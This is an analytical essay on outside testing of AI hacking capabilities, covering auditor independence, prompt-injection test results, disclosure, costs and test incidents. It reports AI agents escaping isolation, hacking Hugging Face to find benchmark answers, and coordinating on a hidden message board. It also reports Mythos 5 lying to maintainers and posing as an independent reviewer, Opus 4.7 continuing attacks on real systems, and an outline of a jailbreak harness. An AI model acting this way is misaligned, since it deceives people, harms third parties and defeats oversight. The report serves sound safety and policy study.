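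Other arrangements give the vendor less control. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies provide it with model access and tokens, and it refuses donations from employees of companies that build frontier models. For a report on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it agreed to let each company approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. The companies had no other editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

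Refusing payment doesn't settle the other questions about independence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove any non-public information from their report except a broad description of the terms, and the investigators also revised the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback.

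The scope was narrow. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts that agents had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. Citing The New York Times, he also wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit.

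Wijk and colleagues describe the terms as an agreement and praise OpenAI for inviting outsiders in so early. Both descriptions could be fair, since OpenAI held all the data and could have refused any investigation. With almost no effort, the investigators protected their readers by listing what was out of scope and stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Microsoft could have included both in its model card without revealing anything about its assessor's methods.

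### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence that such arrangements change results comes from pollution control. Gujarat, a state in western India, required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants.

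About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest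 cuts.

OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results would probably have done little to keep auditors in Gujarat independent. The plant decided whom to hire the next year, so an auditor had a reason to report favourable readings even without a bonus. An AI testing firm with few possible customers faces a similar pressure, however carefully its contracts are worded.

The trial is still an imperfect guide to AI testing, and it does not imply that half of all commissioned AI assessments are false. It changed the choice of auditor, the source of the money and the amount of checking all at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Emissions have a true value that a second engineer can measure with the same kind of instrument, but nobody can check a report of "no critical findings" that way. AI testers publish under their own names, which gives them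 a reputation to protect, while the Gujarat auditors sent their reports to a regulator.

The repeat measurement carries over best. A second tester could rerun a random tenth of the first tester's attempts, and a tester that expected this would have good reason to report carefully. Tech Policy Press has also published a proposal for a common assessment fund that AI companies would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The fund would weaken the tie between a tester and any one vendor. But if vendors could still pick their testers, it would lack the random assignment that Gujarat's new system relied on.

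### Two tests of Auto Mode

In August 2026, a commissioned test and an uninvited one produced very different results for the same product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. In its Auto Mode, it acts without asking the user to approve each step, while a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. The two tests are unusually easy to compare, though Claude Code isn't a security-specialised model.

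Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's Auto Mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models in Auto Mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of Codex.

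On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode that ended with the agent running his code. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that three versions of the attack succeeded in three, three and four out of five runs. News reports quoted these results as 60% to 80%. Rehberger called them "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

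Both sets of figures can be correct, partly because they come from different kinds of attack. Willison (2026) first described Rehberger's work as an attack on Auto Mode's protection against prompt injection, then added a correction that the agent never followed malicious instructions from the website. Trajectory Labs' set did not include attacks of that kind, so the zero result doesn't cover them.

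The two testers also chose attacks differently. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded, and it had tuned that set against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Rehberger searched for an attack that worked on the current product, then measured how reliably it worked, so his percentages don't estimate how often attacks in general succeed. With five runs per version, they are also very imprecise, since three successes in five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But he needed only one reliable attack to prove that the product had a serious gap.

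Zero successes in 720 attempts is also a less precise result than it appears. Counted by scenario, it is zero in 72, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5% on attacks of the same type. Anthropic also reports that, with Auto Mode off and no other safeguards in place, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Because the attacks almost always failed without Auto Mode, the test could hardly measure how much protection Auto Mode added.

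Anthropic disclosed the older target model, the number of runs and the fact that the test left out some safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. In the same article, it published a less flattering result from a test it had commissioned, in which Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the classifier. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic therefore paid for a test that found failures and published them, though readers who remembered only one number from August would probably have remembered the zero.

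Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed. By his account, the company called it a convenience feature backed by a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Crosley considers that position honest and thinks Anthropic should never have promoted the zero as a property of the product. That seems right. A commissioned test with a narrow scope can be competent, but the vendor has to state that scope whenever it cites the result.

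### What security companies did about testers they disliked

Vendors and testers of antivirus and similar products have argued over these questions for decades. In February 2017 NSS Labs, an American testing company, was about to publish a comparison of products that protect computers from attack, including CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike had previously hired NSS Labs for private testing, had come to distrust its methods, and had declined to take part in the public test. CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication.

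CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had obtained Falcon through a reseller in breach of the licence, and that the test was incomplete and badly configured. The judge refused to block the report, and NSS Labs published it with a poor rating for Falcon. The companies settled the lawsuit in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew the result. It acknowledged that it had not properly switched on Falcon's prevention features and that the findings were inaccurate.

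The parties presumably negotiated that statement, which makes it weaker evidence than a court's finding. But NSS Labs had already admitted in 2017 that its test of Falcon was partly incomplete. CrowdStrike tried to suppress the test, and its technical complaint was apparently sound. A rule that let vendors block publication would protect bad products, but if vendors had no chance to check the set-up, testers would publish more errors like this one.

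The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, which vendors and testers founded in 2008, tried to balance the interests of both groups. Its 2018 standard asks testers to tell vendors about a planned test, disclose how they will run it and let vendors comment, but testers keep the right to publish. NSS Labs, a testing company, saw the organisation as a way for vendors to control testers. In September 2018 it sued the organisation, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that vendors had conspired to boycott testers who didn't follow the standard. The defendants rejected the claim, and CrowdStrike accused NSS Labs of running a pay-to-play business. NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike and dropped the rest of the case in 2019, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott.

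Vendors can also choose not to be tested. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, imitates the methods of known hacking groups and publishes how well each security product detects them. Vendors volunteer and pay to take part. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, and the number of participants fell from 19 to 11. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks said they wanted to put their engineers' time into product development and customers' needs. Microsoft gave a similar reason and mentioned its programme to improve its own security.

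All three had advertised excellent results from the previous round, so there is no obvious reason to think they withdrew to avoid bad scores. Preparing for such a test also takes skilled people away from other work. But customers lost a comparison that included three of the largest suppliers, and MITRE could not make them return. A voluntary system of AI testing would have the same weakness, which would matter most when a vendor expected to do badly.

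### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Software vendors were using licences to restrict testing long before CrowdStrike made its argument. After a university benchmark in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow, Oracle added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Other software companies copied it. A vendor of a gated AI model could put the same term in its customer agreement. Even without one, an approved customer who embarrassed the vendor might lose access.

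Criminal law is another worry, because testing a system's security can look like trying to break into it. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy only guides federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. The policy is also about security flaws in computers, and persuading a model to write working malware reveals a failure in its safeguards, which may not count as such a flaw.

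For AI researchers, losing an account can be a more immediate threat than prosecution. The better a tester imitates a criminal, the more likely the vendor's monitoring is to ban the tester. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. It also asks them to protect researchers from account suspension, with the option of letting universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies.

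The second commitment, to leave researchers' accounts alone, would be hard to apply to a permissive hacking model because a criminal could pose as a researcher to get that protection. Letting a university approve applicants would reduce this risk and take the choice of tester away from the vendor. The vendor could still limit researchers to closed test networks and log what they did. The objection is much weaker for a general-purpose model already on public sale.

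### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside testers also depend on the vendor's employees, who know which systems kept records and which earlier tests went wrong. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely those employees can talk. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI wrote that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

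The researchers gave a different account, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports alongside OpenAI's. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

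OpenAI has not published the messages or identified the policies it relied on, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. A manager may also have used a vague policy against people who had become inconvenient. Both explanations could be partly true.

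The effect on testing depends only partly on who was right. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had chilled open disagreement over safety. An employee who has read about Korbak may now answer an evaluator's question more narrowly, or ask a lawyer first. To reduce that caution, a vendor could agree with the tester, before work starts, which employees may speak to the tester and what they may share. The vendor could also promise in writing not to punish anyone who stays within those terms.

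## What does outside testing cost, and can the tests do harm?

Computing is a small part of the cost of testing a security model. One full-length run by Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, took around ten hours and cost about $80, according to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. Labour costs much more, because people have to build the network, keep the test running, read what the model did and try to break its safeguards.

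AISI's own prices for full-length runs were $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus, so Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, estimates a few hundred dollars per run. Drew Breunig gave a much higher figure, $12,500 for a single attempt by Mythos Preview, in an April 2026 essay on security as a spending race. Crosley explains that Breunig had priced all 100 million tokens in the budget as output, the text a model writes, which costs five times as much as the text it reads.

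Single challenges cost even less. AISI reports that Irregular spent under $1 per run on easy challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few.

### An estimate for one model

The estimate below is for a tester examining one model over 20 working days, the period given in the European Union's code of practice. The computing prices are based on figures from AISI and Irregular. The number of tests, the team size and the day rate are assumptions.

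| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 95 tasks, 5 attempts each, $10 per attempt | $4,750 |
| Cyber ranges | 2 ranges, 10 attempts each, $85 per attempt | $1,700 |
| Challenges using real software | 100 challenges, 5 attempts each, $20 per attempt | $10,000 |
| Staff | 5 people for 20 days at $1,500 a day each | $150,000 |
| Total | | $166,450 |

Staff account for 90% of the total, so the cost depends mostly on team size and day rate. At $3,000 a day, the total would be about $316,000. With two people working for one week at the original rate, it would be about $31,000. A model that cost five times as much per token would add about $66,000.

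AISI's experience suggests that skilled labour is the main expense. When it had leading models look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform, the tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. Having models review the source code was easy to set up, but AISI found that it took more human time than any other approach, because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the noise.

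The estimate leaves out the cost of building the tests. A realistic range needs several operating systems, a plausible network and defensive tools (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy range. If four people each worked 100 days in that time at $1,500 a day, the labour cost $600,000, which would add $60,000 to each test if the range were used for ten models. But two successive OpenAI models have already beaten Zero Energy, so a tester may need a new range long before it has tested ten.

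Computing could eventually become the larger expense. Agents need millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for one that takes a week, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. At the price per token of running Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, an attempt that used 2 billion tokens would cost about $1,700. Ten such attempts at each of 20 week-long tasks would cost $340,000, twice the whole estimate above. Falling prices should offset some of this. Anthropic charges 60% less per token for Mythos 5 than it did for Mythos Preview.

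### Who can afford it, and who can do it?

Microsoft or OpenAI could easily afford $166,000, but would notice the demands on their staff more. Charnock and colleagues point out that a vendor's employees have to set up secure access, agree terms and supervise the testers, and that those who know how to do this may not have time. They suggest appointing one person to handle the whole evaluation and using standard terms. Outside testers currently get access for anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and longer tests take up more of the staff's time.

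A start-up with $2 million in annual revenue would spend about 8% of it on the same test, and might need another test for each major new version. It may also have no employee who has ever arranged secure access for a tester.

But a small vendor may not need the full test. If it has adapted someone else's model, the tester can use published results for the original and focus on what the vendor changed. Small models are also cheap to run. Twenty range attempts at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price would cost about $24. If a model fails the easy tasks even with a generous token budget, the tester can reasonably skip the hardest range. Two people might finish such a test in a week. Cost is therefore a better reason to fit the test to the model than to skip testing.

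Qualified testers are harder to find than the money for testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names four outside organisations as examples of the field: Apollo Research, METR, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute and Irregular. Only Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. The paper also reports that AISI assessed 30 models in two years, across several subjects. That is one every three and a half weeks, slightly faster than a single team could manage at 20 working days per model.

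The same few firms also work on multiple tests. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and has helped AISI, and SpecterOps helped build both The Last Ones and Zero Energy. A mistake by one of these firms can affect several vendors' tests.

Ordinary security-testing companies could do part of the work. Many already try to steal accounts or trick employees on behalf of clients, and those skills would be useful for testing how well a vendor vets its customers. They would probably be worse at getting the best performance out of a model.

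### Theft, leaks and tampering

Outside testing gives more people access to a model that criminals and rival companies might want. Hurel and colleagues mapped the risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

Some of the threats from outside testing are hypothetical, but there is a precedent for leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most tests of hacking skill do not require access to the parameters.

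The controls below come from their list:

| Risk | How it could happen | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A tester copies the parameters, or collects enough answers to train an imitation | Secure hardware that prevents copying; limits on queries; session logs; staff screening |
| Leaks | A tester loses transcripts, internal documents or notes on how to get past the safeguards | Tools that stop data leaving; secure storage; staff training; a duty to report leaks |
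| Tampering | Somebody with permission to alter the model removes its safety training or plants a hidden trigger | Retraining only in an isolated environment; restricted access to parts of the safety training |
| Misused accounts | An intruder steals a tester's login, or an account stays open after the test | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; automatic expiry |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model as the riskiest kind of access, but they list no separate controls for tampering. The controls in the table come from their entry on jailbreaks. A vendor could remove most of the danger by letting testers alter only a separate copy and deleting it afterwards, but would still have to protect the copy from theft.

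In most tests of attack skill, the tester only sends requests and reads outputs, so it never holds the model's parameters. The main danger is then that someone steals the tester's account, which may give access to a version of the model without the filters and monitoring applied to ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues also note that a dishonest evaluator could use such a version to plan an attack. They think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use.

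Vendors of gated models have a weaker case for keeping testers out on security grounds, because they have already accepted similar risks by giving customers access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations. Adding two testing organisations with comparable security would hardly increase the chance of a stolen account. The security objection is stronger when testers need a version without safeguards that no customer receives.

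Strict controls can also leave fewer testers to choose from. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before getting access, and a university team or a three-person firm might fail it. The vendor could instead let them work on its premises, as OpenAI did with the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### A British test that reached GitHub

In the summer of 2026, the models under test were a more immediate danger than thieves. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in one run, so Mythos 5 must have acted without authorisation in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

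AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the vendors' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people and systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with the right instructions did the same.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code. According to AISI's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent then emailed both of the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer.

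The maintainers did not accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But one member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

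AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and cut off internet access for agents in cyber tests. According to Crosley, it announced on 1 October that it was resuming most of its evaluation work. It is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

### Break-ins from Irregular's test environment

Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between a vendor and an outside tester. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines in Irregular's test environment were in fact online, and neither company had noticed. Three models then attacked real systems, mostly in the belief that these were part of the exercise:

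- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company, where it obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised each time that the system was real, but did not stop.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole its credentials and used them to go further. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
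- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic did not start looking for them until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. By October Anthropic had reported a fourth incident, according to Crosley.

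Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began. It promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on outside testers. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as intended). That description is fair for the research model but generous for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company.

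### OpenAI's own test

The most damaging incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, with no outside tester involved. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without its usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work on isolated computers. They could install software only through Artifactory, an internal service that was connected to the internet.

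The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. They also used the service as a message board. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents communicated this way, and 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had reinforced similar cheating.

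Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines or processes that handle its datasets. According to OpenAI, they obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service.

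OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but decided the test could continue. After the agents overloaded Artifactory in early July, OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents.

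OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has also isolated test machines more strictly and delayed its largest planned training run.

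A ban on outside testing would not have prevented this attack. The three cases are evidence that hacking tests are dangerous, whoever runs them. Outside testing also adds to the danger, because it means more runs and because each company can assume the other has checked the network, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular. Outsiders can avoid much of that risk by reviewing a vendor's existing results. For example, an outsider could have checked Microsoft's saved CyberGym inputs on a disconnected computer without putting anyone in danger.

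### Should a hacking test have internet access?

Real attackers can download tools, read manuals and look up newly published flaws, so testing a model without internet access may understate what they could do with it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers need conditions "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", as quoted in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). He suggests giving certain models controlled internet access during tests.

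Other security specialists prefer to isolate the tests, as companies have normally done with malicious software for a generation. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, and thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had also disabled the filters. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* criticises using instructions instead of technical barriers. Anthropic's experience supports that criticism, because its instructions contained a false statement about the network and made real targets seem fictional.

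Isolated tests can still produce alarming results, as when GPT-6 Astra found its database zero-day in Irregular's offline test. OpenAI's staff got further with the same model online, but they also gave it far more computing power, so the difference may have little to do with internet access. Offline tests can therefore prove that a model is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe.

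Testers can also imitate much of the internet by supplying copies of software libraries and web pages, or by building a fake GitHub with simulated maintainers. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and now requires a specific justification for internet access. Keeping tests offline unless access is justified is the better default, because testers can warn readers that an offline score may be too low, while online tests can involve open-source maintainers who never agreed to take part.

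Isolation can fail too, as it did at OpenAI, so the strongest models need live monitoring even when they are offline. Keeping one person on watch day and night for two weeks, in three shifts a day at $1,500 each, would add $63,000 to the cost of testing, more than a third of the estimate for the whole test. Automated monitoring could reduce that cost, but somebody would still have to be available to stop the run.

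## How much of a test report can safely be made public?

Even a tester who has isolated a model and watched it closely can do harm by publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it, but a tester can also publish too little for the results to be useful. Irregular faced this choice with GPT-6 Astra, which found new flaws in a database, a browser and a phone during testing. Irregular published the model's scores but described the flaws only in general terms.

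### Five degrees of disclosure

In the table below, a buyer is a company considering the model. A defender is anyone, such as a hospital, who protects systems that somebody might use the model to attack.

| What becomes public | What a buyer learns | What a defender learns | What a regulator learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | Only the vendor's own claims | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
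| A statement that a test took place | Somebody outside the company looked at the model | Almost nothing | There is a report to ask for | Almost nothing |
| A summary that names the tester | Who reached the conclusion, and whether they are competent | Which kinds of attack to expect | Whom to question | Which broad skills the model has |
| Scores with methods | Whether the result applies to the buyer's own use | How urgent the threat is, and which defences the test left out | Whether the evidence supports the vendor's decision | Roughly how much time and money an attack might take |
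| The full report | Details that few buyers can use | Exactly what to fix | Everything the tester found | Unfixed flaws and ways past the safeguards |

Microsoft's three sentences about its unnamed assessor belong in the second row, OpenAI's account of the US government's tests of GPT-5.5 in the third, and the AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview in the fourth. Attackers gain by far the most from the last step, while buyers gain most from the two before it.

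A regulator can also read the full report in confidence, so the public version need not serve everyone. Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends this approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix problems. ISED wants evaluators to be open by default and to justify what they withhold.

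### Flaws that nobody has fixed

Security researchers usually handle new flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, they agree on a deadline, often ninety days, and the finder publishes the details once a fix is out or the deadline has passed. Irregular wrote that it was disclosing all of GPT-6 Astra's discoveries responsibly, and that it had left out technical details because some of the flaws might still exist in systems in use.

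Even a general description of a flaw can reveal a good deal. Irregular disclosed that the database is open-source and widely used, that the flaw corrupts memory, and that it affects several release lines. Perhaps a dozen databases fit that description, and an attacker with a comparable model could try them one by one. But Irregular also disclosed that the attacker needs network access to the server, which helps defenders because they can restrict which machines may connect to their databases without waiting for a fix.

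The description of the phone flaw is probably more revealing and less useful. Irregular named the permission a malicious app needs and said the app could then change or delete text messages. It also outlined how the model found the flaw. An attacker now knows which part of a phone's software to examine, though not which phone. Owners can do little except refuse apps permission to read their messages. Irregular could have written only that an app could alter data without the right permission, and few readers would have needed more detail.

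Irregular could safely have added other facts. It wrote that the model had found "multiple" zero-days but did not say how many. It also gave no date for its reports to the makers and no deadline for publishing the details, so readers cannot tell when they will be able to check the claims.

A cryptographic commitment would let readers check later that a withheld report had not been changed. The tester runs the full technical report through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of the text, and publishes the fingerprint at once. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the fingerprint, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different fingerprint. When the tester releases the report months later, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the text is the same. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks testers to note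 whether they used such a mechanism.

Delayed disclosure works less well when models find flaws faster than people can fix them. Mozilla has staff to work through the 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found, but a project run by two volunteers might not fix ten in 90 days. Publishing on schedule would then expose the project's users to attack, but without a deadline a careless maker can leave a flaw in place for years. A reasonable compromise is to keep the deadline but extend it for makers who are visibly working on a fix.

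Keeping a flaw secret matters less after a fix comes out, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed. It still matters, since many owners install updates late.

### Test tasks that leak into training data

*Best Practice* (2026) recommends keeping test questions, answers or both private so that the tasks stay out of training data. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions.

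According to ISED, a tester has to withhold most of its tasks, not just a few, because a developer can use the published ones as patterns for large numbers of similar training tasks. The withheld tasks also help the tester detect such training. If a model scores 90% on the public tasks and 60% on private ones of the same difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the public tasks or very similar ones.

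Private tasks can leak during the test itself. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, testers have to send each task there, and the vendor could keep a copy. OpenAI says it has given outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not store what they send. If a vendor doesn't offer this, careful testers should assume they can use each private task only once.

The US standards agency NIST has launched a more controlled version of the idea, a programme that scores models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, though the first tests are of models that interpret images.

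ISED suggests that testers explain how they built and validated the task set, and perhaps add invented examples, to help readers judge tasks they can't see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, goes further. It advises developers to give the omitted details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and to print that body's statement in the model report. A government could also classify an entire test, but the public would then have to trust its word about both the tasks and the scores.

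### Accounts of weak safeguards

People can use a precise description of how a tester got past a model's safeguards to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that reviewers need thorough documents but warns that details of safeguards could help people exploit them.

OpenAI has shown how much a company can publish about an attack without giving instructions for repeating it. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) outlines how the AI Security Institute built its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The institute used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a custom harness that inserted a reusable pattern into each conversation and kept it there as the conversation went on. The playbook does not disclose the pattern.

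An attacker who reads this learns that automation helps, which a competent attacker would have guessed, and still has to find a pattern that works. Other readers learn that the institute attacked the model with purpose-built software, so a vendor whose testers only typed requests into a chat window has much weaker evidence that its safeguards hold.

The right delay before publishing a jailbreak can be shorter or longer than for a software flaw. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can change a filter for all its customers in a day, without waiting for anyone to install an update. But the change may block only the exact wording the tester used, while close variants still work. For an open-weight model, there may never be a safe date to publish it, because people keep using the copies they have downloaded.

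The same approach suits customer vetting and monitoring. A vendor could publish that it caught 17 of 20 staged attempts at misuse and took a median of six hours to do so. But it should keep secret the exact thresholds that trigger an account review, since a patient attacker could stay just below them.

### Trade secrets

Vendors often have a commercial reason to withhold material too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information.

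Some of this concern is legitimate. A tester may see how a vendor built its harness or what data it used for training, and a firm that tests several vendors' models could carry one company's methods to another without meaning to. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 cover much more than that, and one makes the terms of the agreement itself confidential. A tester bound by that clause might need OpenAI's permission to reveal who paid for the test or how long the contract allowed for it, though neither fact would help a competitor build a better model.

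A confidential annex can protect details that need to stay secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the complete report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The company would have a formal chance to correct factual errors but no say over the conclusions.

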